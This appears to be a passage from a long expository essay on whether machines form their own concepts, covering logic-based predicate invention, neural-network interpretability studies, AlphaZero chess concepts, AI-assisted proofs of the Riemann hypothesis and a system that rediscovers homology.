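Evans and colleagues describe three theories that fit:

- **Hidden states.** Each sensor cycles through three states. It is on in the first two and off in the third, and the two sensors start at different points in the cycle.
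- **An unseen object.** There is a third sensor, c. The three form a ring, and at each moment every sensor takes on the previous reading of its neighbour.
- **Moving sensors.** The sensors move around a ring of three cells. A sensor is on in a black cell and off in a white one.

The engine selects the theory with the smallest total of starting facts and literals in the rules. The totals are 16, 12 and 17, so it selects the theory with the unseen object. All three theories also fill in the missing readings, and each has both sensors on at moment 10.

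In this sequence, c is off exactly when a and b are both on, so one could define its readings in terms of theirs. Treating c as a third sensor is still useful because the same two short rules then apply to all three.

The designers supply the readings in symbolic form, along with constraints such as "every sensor is either on or off, but not both". They also require every theory to be unified. For example, a chain of relations must connect any two objects, and every predicate must belong to some constraint.

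Evans and colleagues tested the engine by holding back the last moment of each sequence and having the engine predict it. They counted a prediction as correct only if every reading was right. The engine succeeded on 249 of 256 cellular automata, each a ring of 11 cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The input didn't specify which cells were next to each other, so the engine had to invent a relation that arranged them in order. It also succeeded on 22 of 30 rhythms and tunes, and on 23 of 30 letter puzzles such as "a, b, b, c, c, d, d". It did much better than small neural networks, but they were at a disadvantage because each had only one short sequence to learn from.

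Removing the requirement that every predicate belong to a constraint reduced accuracy on the cellular automata from 97% to 5%. The engine treats a fact as true until something incompatible with it happens. If nothing makes "on" and "off" incompatible, a sensor that was on and then turns off will be recorded as both from then on.

The unity condition that relations connect all the objects seems to have contributed little in the tests reported in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020). Dropping it lowered accuracy on the automata only to 96% and made no difference on the tunes, although the paper describes performance as noticeably worse when any one of the unity conditions is removed.

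### Telling useful predicates from clutter

In 1995 Stefan Kramer identified three difficulties in predicate invention: deciding when to invent a predicate, choosing how many arguments to give it, and judging its quality.

The search grows quickly with the number of arguments a predicate can have. If a rule can contain six variables, as in POPPI's main experiments, there are six ways to fill in a predicate with one argument, 36 with two and 216 with three. Some systems avoid this problem by having the user declare in advance that there will be a new relation between, say, two people. Cropper and Dumančić remark that this rather defeats the purpose of having the learner invent predicates.

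Judging a new predicate is harder because a learner can explain anything if it invents enough predicates. Evans and colleagues prove this for the Apperception Engine, which could give each sensor a different new property at every moment, with rules that lead from each property to the next. Such a theory reproduces any sequence of readings without finding a pattern in it. The engine's preference for simple theories is meant to exclude such explanations, but it doesn't always do so. When only the third of 20 readings differed from the rest, the engine invented three properties just to count up to it.

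A later version can treat a few readings as errors. It was still 88% accurate when 30% of the readings were wrong, but it needed sequences about three times as long to recognise simple patterns. The number of errors the designer expects in the data can therefore affect whether an invented property is clutter.

Each learned predicate adds options to every later search, so even a useful one can hinder the learner on other tasks. Forgetgol, another version of Metagol, therefore removes learned predicates from its background knowledge as well as adding them. Cropper and colleagues report that this can reduce the number of programs it has to search and the number of examples it needs.

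### Does a definable predicate count as new?

"Parent" adds no expressive power, since "mother or father" already expresses it. If invention requires an increase in expressive power, the learner in the first example invented nothing. But it did form a concept in the sense of something it can reuse, and it used that concept to reach the right conclusion about Ben.

Other invented predicates go further. Two rules are enough to define "ancestor":

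- ancestor(x, y) if parent(x, y).
- ancestor(x, z) if parent(x, y) and ancestor(y, z).

No first-order formula built from "parent" defines the ancestor relation. The two rules don't define it in ordinary first-order logic either, because they would still be true if everyone were everyone's ancestor. They do define it in a logic program, where anything the rules don't imply counts as false. A learner that can write recursive rules can therefore invent a relation that first-order logic can't define from the learner's starting vocabulary. Its designers made this possible by choosing to treat whatever the rules don't imply as false.

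The hidden states in the Apperception Engine's first theory are another example. At moment 1 both sensors are on, but a is in the second state and b is in the first. The only relation in the theory links a to b and b to a, so any description that uses only this relation and the current readings is true of both sensors or neither. Such a description can't define "in the first state", by the reasoning in Padoa's test. The new property works as a memory, because a sensor in the first state has just come on and a sensor in the second is about to go off.

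A follower of Fodor would point out that the engine searched only through theories that its language could already describe. But the designers just had to supply a general form for theories and a way to compare them, without having to think of these particular states.

### Language models that propose predicates

Logic-based learners give the predicates they invent labels like inv1. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such predicates are valid but have no meaningful names until somebody interprets them. The lack of meaningful names is inconvenient for people, and it also prevents a program from using the meaning of a word to identify old predicates that might help with a new task. Language models can supply the names and also propose the definitions.

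In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with Aleph, an older ILP system that cannot invent predicates itself. The combined system had to learn nine types of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. To stop the model from recalling the rules of poker, they presented each hand as a train and each card as a carriage, with shapes for suits and numbered loads for ranks. When they asked the model what the data described, it did not recognise poker.

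ADVENT works as follows:

1. Aleph makes a quick search on a small sample of the examples. If it finds only rules that each cover a single example, the system concludes that it needs a new predicate.
2. The language model sees five positive and two negative examples, along with any predicates from earlier tasks. It proposes new predicates and writes definitions for them in Prolog, a logic programming language.
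3. Prolog checks that the definitions work and runs them on a sample of the examples. The model sees the results and can revise its proposals, for up to three rounds in all.
4. Aleph uses the new predicates to search for a rule.

To define a one-pair hand, the model first proposed a predicate for two cards of the same suit. Prolog showed that negative examples also satisfied this predicate. The model then queried the suits and ranks in each hand and identified a repeated rank in all the positive examples.

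Yu and colleagues tested seven language models and counted a run as successful only if it produced the correct rule:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 hands |
| With predicates from a language model, unchecked | 58% |
| With the model criticising its own predicates | 73% |
| With Prolog checking them (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without predicates from earlier tasks | 67% |

Checking the definitions against examples raised one model's success rate from 31% to 93%. Another model did worse when it criticised its own work than when its work wasn't checked at all. Having earlier predicates available helped most with hands that combine simpler hands. For a straight flush, which is both a straight and a flush, the success rate rose from 63% to 94%. For a plain flush it fell from 100% to 91%, possibly because the model now had irrelevant predicates to consider.

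The comparison with Aleph alone is less informative because Aleph could not express that two cards were distinct, or that one rank was four higher than another, whereas the language model could use both ideas in its definitions. Some of the improvement therefore came from a larger set of basic relations. When Aleph worked with cards in fixed positions, it learned six of the nine hands without any help. Yu and colleagues did not compare ADVENT with Metagol or POPPI, which can invent predicates, and they tested it only on poker hands.

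Ross King helped to build Adam, a robot that planned and carried out its own experiments on yeast genes. In his August 2026 survey of the wider field, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, he considers language models a substantial advance because they readily propose meaningful names, definitions and relations. But he regards the claim that they have solved predicate invention "as a research programme rather than a completed result". In his view, a proposed concept becomes scientifically useful only when it compresses observations, supports correct predictions, plays a part in explanations and survives experiments.

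ADVENT's predicates meet the first two requirements, since they led to short rules that correctly classify poker hands. The last requirement hardly applies to them, because people made up the rules of poker. It would apply to a new predicate that grouped yeast genes. Prolog could check that the definition fits the existing data, but only further experiments could show whether the grouped genes behave alike. King adds that today's AI systems for science still mostly state their hypotheses in languages that people chose for them.

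## Do neural networks form concepts that nobody gave them?

POPPI's invented predicates are easy to find because each one has a symbol and a definition, but concepts in a neural network have neither. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, transforms that list in a series of layers, and produces an output. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that control each transformation, until the outputs are good. If the network forms a concept, researchers have to find it in the lists of numbers that the layers produce.

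### Concepts as directions

Each number in a list is the activity of one unit. A network often spreads a concept over many units, though it could use a separate unit for each concept. The table shows the activity of both units in an invented two-unit network for four words.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 | Unit 1 plus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 7 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| father | 4 | 7 | −3 | 11 |
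| aunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| uncle | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5 |

Neither unit distinguishes women from men by itself, because unit 1 has the same activity for "aunt" and "father", and unit 2 has the same activity for "mother" and "uncle". But unit 1's activity minus unit 2's is 3 for both women and −3 for both men, and the sum of their activities is 11 for both parents and 5 for the aunt and uncle. Later layers can calculate and reuse either quantity, so the network has the concepts "female" and "parent" without a symbol or dedicated unit for either.

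If we plot the words as points on a plane, each concept is a direction. Going from "father" to "mother" changes the activity in the same way as going from "uncle" to "aunt". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a famous real example from Word2Vec, a program that learns a list of numbers for each word from text. Taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". A network can store more concepts than it has units by using directions that overlap slightly, provided few concepts are active at once. Some concepts take other shapes. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

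Researchers can look for a concept by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts a label from the network's activity. To find "parent" in the invented network, they would give the probe the activity for many words, each labeled as referring to a parent or not, and the probe would learn to add the activity of the two units. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network may not use it.

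A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a version in which an encoder converts the activity into a new list of numbers, most of which are zero. A decoder then reconstructs the original activity from that list, and training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Researchers call the entries in the list features, and they work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

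Researchers test whether the network uses a direction by changing the activity along it. In the invented network, subtracting 3 from unit 1 and adding 3 to unit 2 turns the activity for "mother" into the activity for "father", and the output should change to match. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment on a direction associated with refusing requests in language models. Removing the direction made the models refuse far less often, and adding it made them refuse more.

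### A network that adds by turning in a circle

Researchers fully understand very few of the methods that neural networks learn. One is a method for addition on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to add any two numbers on a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes after 4. Its training data included the answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

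The trained network adds a and b as follows:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a goes at the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. It combines the two positions with identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the position of a + b. A full turn leads back to the start, so the network never has to subtract 113.
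3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer scores 1, which is the highest possible score.
4. It does this for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

For example, 100 plus 50 is 37 on this clock. With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37, because numbers eight apart are next to each other on that frequency's circle. They are far apart on some of the other circles, so if all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

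Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network. The layer before the output has ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the network's error, while removing only those ten made it do worse than random guessing.

The circles relate 113 arbitrary labels to one another, and the network uses the circles to add pairs that were not in its training data. It therefore formed a concept that nobody gave it, by the standard of reuse. The researchers could recognise the concept because mathematicians already knew it.

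The designers did influence which method the network learned. At first it memorised the training examples, and it could answer new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Without a penalty on large weights, or something similar, it never learned to answer them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings can produce a different method, and that a simpler type of network uses many more frequencies than a transformer does. But nobody chose the number 14. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies the network ends up using to a kind of lottery among its random starting weights.

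### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its activity corresponded to many human chess concepts. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. However, the researchers could only look for concepts they already knew. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

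AlphaZero picks a move by searching through possible continuations with the help of its network. Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered, and searched for a direction v such that, at every step:

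v · (activity in the preferred continuation) ≥ v · (activity in the worse continuation).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the invented network, the direction (1, −1) gives the difference between the units, and (1, 1) gives their sum. Many directions can satisfy the condition, so Schut and colleagues chose one with as few large entries as possible. They also searched with the inequality reversed, to find plans that work by avoiding something.

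This produced many candidates, and they applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each direction from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games, and then from its activity during games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

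About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but it doesn't show that no person ever had the concept.

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

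| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before training and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With so few players and puzzles, some of the improvement could be chance. No grandmaster practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison, so they may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. The tests on earlier versions of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and training them on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than training them on a concept.

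In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here. Schut and colleagues admit it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

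A combination of familiar ideas counts as a concept if a player can reuse it in other positions, even if one could say that AlphaZero only recombined such ideas. POPPI's "parent" also consisted of relations that POPPI already had. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, adds evidence that concept directions affect AlphaZero's play, since strengthening one improved its performance on puzzles that matched the concept.

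Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The accuracy figures alone don't establish this, because the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

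### Do language models only recombine our concepts?

AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, but a language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing. If researchers find the concept of truth or sentiment in its activity, the obvious explanation is that it learned the concept from that text. The model can combine such concepts in endless new ways, but this doesn't show that it forms new ones, because a logical system with a fixed vocabulary can do the same.

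Several recent results fit this view. Pierucci and colleagues describe a proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that further training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. If this is right, we can describe the assistant's goals and beliefs in roughly human terms. Pierucci and colleagues also describe a method for finding patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's answer. These patterns are evidence that part of what happens inside a model corresponds to our words, but the method can't show how much of the rest does, because it searches only for patterns linked to words.

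A more general reason to expect human-like concepts is that a hard enough task may have only a few good solutions, so systems that succeed at it will resemble each other. The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that this principle holds for language, and imagines aliens who learn to write by reading everything people have ever written. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that even the aliens' brains could probably teach us something about human language. This reply is reasonable, but it would hold even if the aliens' concepts only partly overlapped with ours.

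The strongest evidence that language models form concepts of their own comes from cases where prediction requires information that the text does not state. For example, many documents start a new line after a fixed number of characters. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a series of code numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. To predict where a line will end, it has to compute how many characters each piece contains and keep a running total.

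*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Ten features each respond to a certain range of the number of characters so far in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so which features are active, and how strongly, indicates the count. Together the features trace a twisting curve through six dimensions. Other parts of the model rotate a similar curve for the line's width so that the two match at a particular distance from the end of the line.

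In one example, each line had room for 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The model predicted that the next word would be "aluminum", which would not fit, so it started a new line. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, and this changed whether the model started a new line.

People have the concept of a character count, and the model's training text no doubt discussed it. But such discussion doesn't provide a way to track the count while predicting text, so the model had to develop the overlapping ranges and the curve during training. These are more like the "place cells" in the brains of mice, which respond to particular locations, than anything in the training text.

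The curve may explain only part of how a model counts characters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined another model and found that a helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the relevant activity for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range went up to 300. Removing the helix had little effect on line-breaking within the shorter range, which suggests that the model had another way to count.

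### Distinctions without a human concept

Pierucci and colleagues consider the more radical possibility that language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They point out that researchers could locate such a distinction, measure when it is active and use it to change the model's behaviour, yet still be unable to say what it means.

Part of their argument is mathematical. We can list all finite descriptions from shortest to longest. If the network's activity can vary continuously, it has infinitely many possible states, and every way of dividing those states into two groups is a possible distinction. No list can include all these distinctions, so some have no finite description.

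The proof is correct, but it would also apply to a thermometer with a continuous scale, so it does not show that trained networks use any of these distinctions. A real computer also has only finitely many states, so each distinction has a finite description, though it may be far too long to read. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models use distinctions that people cannot express.

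The lack of a word for something is only limited evidence that people lack the concept. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, but English speakers can also see the difference and describe it with two words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that concepts vary between human cultures and languages, so there is no single human standard for a model to match.

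### Coining words for a machine's concepts

If a model has a useful concept that we lack, we could name the concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people should do this whenever they create a shared vocabulary with machines. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in ordinary English might express any machine concept. But people would be much worse at communicating if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not easily form words like "houseboat". The word "parent" was useful in the family knowledge base for the same reason.

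A language model represents every word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word with its own list and train only that list. To capture the standard for a good answer in Google's model Gemma, they had it write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the new word on the difference between the best and the worst. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. In one case, they asked for an extremely "not good" recipe and Gemma refused to provide any recipe. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the researchers could learn something about its standards from the new word.

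Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for the language model Gemma to represent seven types of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. Gemma could also partly describe what the words meant, although its training had included no definitions. For example, it described the "wrong" type of answer as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

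A model can easily invent an explanation, so Hewitt and colleagues tested each one by substituting it for the new word. Longer descriptions reached 83% on average. But a second model wrote these descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, so they may reflect Gemma's behaviour as well as the content of its answers. Even the best single-word synonym for each concept averaged only 39%.

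Some of the synonyms were odd. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The example shows that models can associate a familiar word with a meaning that people would not, but the concept, brevity, is an ordinary human one.

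People chose most of the concepts in these experiments. The concept closest to being a machine's own was "likely", which describes answers that Gemini would consider more probable than a standard answer. People can define this concept but would struggle to say what such answers have in common. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when given a new word for the concept, but only 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The method can therefore name a pattern that people can't easily describe, as long as they can collect examples of it.

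### What the researchers and designers put in

Someone who looks for a human concept in a network may find it because they supplied the labels. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give the example of a single unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Calling it a "sentiment" unit encourages people to assume that it matches what they mean by sentiment. McDermott saw the same danger in calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND.

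Researchers can reply that interventions show whether the network uses a direction, whatever they call it. They can also start with a method that needs no labels. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first studied line-breaking with probes, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. Features found without labels then led them to the right quantities. Even an accurate probe can mislead. One of theirs predicted the character count almost perfectly by treating it as a position on a straight line, although the model represents it along a curve.

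But the results of methods without labels depend on how researchers run them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one experiment on the language model Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each but shared only 30% of them. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses.

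This is a serious objection to treating the number of features as the number of a model's concepts. It is weaker against a particular concept that researchers have confirmed in several ways. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count features with autoencoder-like tools of different sizes, and the curve and the interventions do not depend on exactly where one feature ends and the next begins. Nanda and colleagues found the circles directly in the weights of the network that adds.

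People choose each network's design, its training data and its objective, which is what training rewards. Fodor's followers can add that the design already determines every possible setting of the weights. These facts are the remaining objection to saying that networks form their own concepts, but people can choose a design and an objective without supplying the concepts. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and rewarded it for winning, but neither they nor the grandmasters learned from this about the bishop move that makes a queen sacrifice possible.

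The training objective limits what a network learns. AlphaZero formed concepts that help to win at chess, and Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to count characters because counting helps to predict text. Neither chose its own objective, and AlphaZero had no way to decide to pursue any question about chess other than how to win.

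## Do machines that prove hard theorems also form mathematical concepts?

People have chosen most of the goals of AI systems that prove theorems, just as AlphaZero's designers chose its goal. In 2026 such systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had stated these problems using existing concepts. A proof might use only those concepts or introduce new ones, so solving a problem does not show whether the machine formed new concepts.

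### Who does what in a machine-checked proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum encodes the prime numbers because it equals a product with one factor for each prime. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the usual estimate.

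On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), it consisted of 17,374,215 lines of code for the proof assistant Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

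People had already written the definitions of the zeta function and the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Claude and Alpöge searched for a proof, and Lean checked every step. But Lean cannot check whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean by it. If the library's version of the hypothesis had accidentally covered only zeros with an imaginary part between 0 and 100, a modest calculation could have proved it, and Lean would have accepted the proof.

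The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, using checks that didn't require anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

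Riemann had supplied the target, as *Principia* did for the Logic Theorist. Alpöge and Claude both guided the search. According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in a simpler setting and then directed the search towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion at a late stage.

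It is harder to say who supplied the definitions. A Lean proof of this size has many of its own, besides those it takes from Mathlib. Its own definitions cannot have changed what follows from the axioms, but they may have made a proof feasible to find. Mathematicians are still working out whether any of them are useful elsewhere.

### New connections between old ideas

Many people expected the Riemann hypothesis to require new mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls two predictions by the Fields Medalist Terence Tao. In March 2026, Tao said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, he said that AI still could not make headway on the problem, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks later.

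The October prediction was wrong, but the one from March may turn out to be right because it allowed for a new connection. The proof is only two weeks old, and Zador writes that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Volunteers have been shortening its code and mapping its steps. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk that Thorne, a number theorist, gave about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December.

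The evidence is firmer for a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that no zero of the zeta function has a real part larger than some fixed number below 1. OpenAI released an AI proof of it on 6 October, among 377 results, and number theorists have since analysed the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need them. It relies on hidden connections between old concepts. Alexander Dunn, who helped to pioneer some of the techniques it uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

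The result is still major. Maksym Radziwiłł, who also developed some of those techniques, says the vast majority of the consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. So a problem can go unsolved for over a century even though experts have all the concepts they need to solve it.

A connection between old ideas can itself be a concept if it is reusable, as AlphaZero's combinations of familiar chess ideas were. The quasi-Riemann proof contains such a concept only if its method works on other problems.

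### A map of the Riemann proof

Zador, a neuroscientist, had heard mathematicians say that AI proofs draw on more areas of mathematics than human ones. With Claude's help, he mapped five proofs written in Lean. Two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, came from work with AI. People found the other three, which prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

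He divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers. He then had software assign each Lean file to a field, based on the file's name and the names of the results in it. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others. It also has the highest share of links between fields, with 29% of the links from one step to another joining steps in different fields.

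Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software generated the whole map from the text and the Lean code. The files for Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes proof were sorted more roughly than the rest. Such sorting is uncertain. In a separate map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the classifier and a language model assign a file to the same field only about half the time.

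The comparison also covers five different theorems, so it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the theorem being proved. A human proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have needed 12 fields too. The number of fields a proof uses also doesn't show whether it contains a new concept, since a proof within a single field can introduce one.

Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could. In his view, every theorem already follows from the axioms, so the hard part is finding a path to it. This fairly describes a proof, but Alpöge's account suggests that the search relied less on brute force than the comparison implies. Alpöge had chosen a simpler setting to start with.

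### A small system that rediscovers homology

A system that has to pose its own conjectures is a more direct test of concept formation. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tested it on a famous episode in the history of geometry.

In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the formula fails for a picture frame with mitred corners, because the frame has a hole. It has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

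Mathematicians eventually explained such exceptions with homology, a way of detecting holes by algebra. For a surface made of triangles, it uses two matrices. Matrix A records which vertices lie at the ends of each edge, and matrix B records which edges surround each triangle. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent of one another, and its nullity is the number of remaining columns. Three "Betti numbers" then describe the surface:

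- b₀ = V − rank of A, which counts the separate pieces.
- b₁ = nullity of A − rank of B, which is twice the number of holes in a sphere or a ring.
- b₂ = nullity of B, which is 1 for any single sphere or ring.

The table shows the calculation for a tetrahedron, which counts as a sphere here, and for the smallest ring one can build from triangles in the standard way.

| | V, E, F | Rank and nullity of A | Rank and nullity of B | b₀, b₁, b₂ | V − E + F |
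|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4, 6, 4 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Ring | 7, 21, 14 | 6 and 15 | 13 and 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 |

In both rows, V − E + F equals b₀ − b₁ + b₂. Mathematicians generally credit Henri Poincaré with proving this equality in the 1890s. Aggarwal and colleagues asked whether a machine could find both expressions and relate them.

Their system works in rounds of up to 50 conjectures:

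1. A conjecturing program steers a search for formulas that fit data about many surfaces. It combines these formulas into a statement.
2. A sceptical program changes how much attention the search pays to each surface, so that it may see mostly spheres at first and rings later.
3. A prover tries to prove the statement. If it succeeds and the statement passes some simple checks, the round ends, with a large reward for the conjecturing program and an equal penalty for the sceptical one.

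Aggarwal and colleagues supplied the dimensions, ranks and nullities of the two matrices as variables, along with addition, subtraction, multiplication, equality, "and", "implies" and "not". This vocabulary did not include V − E + F or the Betti numbers. The prover had some background theorems of linear algebra. The conjecturing program received a small reward for longer statements.

In the main experiment, which used spheres and rings, the researchers counted how often each expression appeared in the conjectures. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed or altered:

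| Version | Conjectures with V − E + F | Conjectures with b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| No sceptical program | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| No reward for provable statements | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Unreliable proof scores | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Formula search alone | 0% | 0% |

Only the full system related the two expressions, that is, found a statement such as "if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F = 2". Rewarding provable statements made b₁ more common but had little effect on V − E + F. This fits the history, since Euler noticed a pattern in numbers and mathematicians later developed the Betti numbers while trying to prove why it held. The evidence is modest because each version had only 15 rounds, and the margins of error for b₁ overlap between the full system and the one without the sceptical program.

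The critics of BACON would object that the researchers had done the hardest part by choosing the variables. Once the ranks and nullities are supplied, b₁ takes only one subtraction to compute. Aggarwal and colleagues accept that realising such matrices encode shape was a breakthrough, and that their experiment could not entirely control for this. But the formula search had the same variables and operations, and it produced 750 statements without finding either expression (last row of the table).

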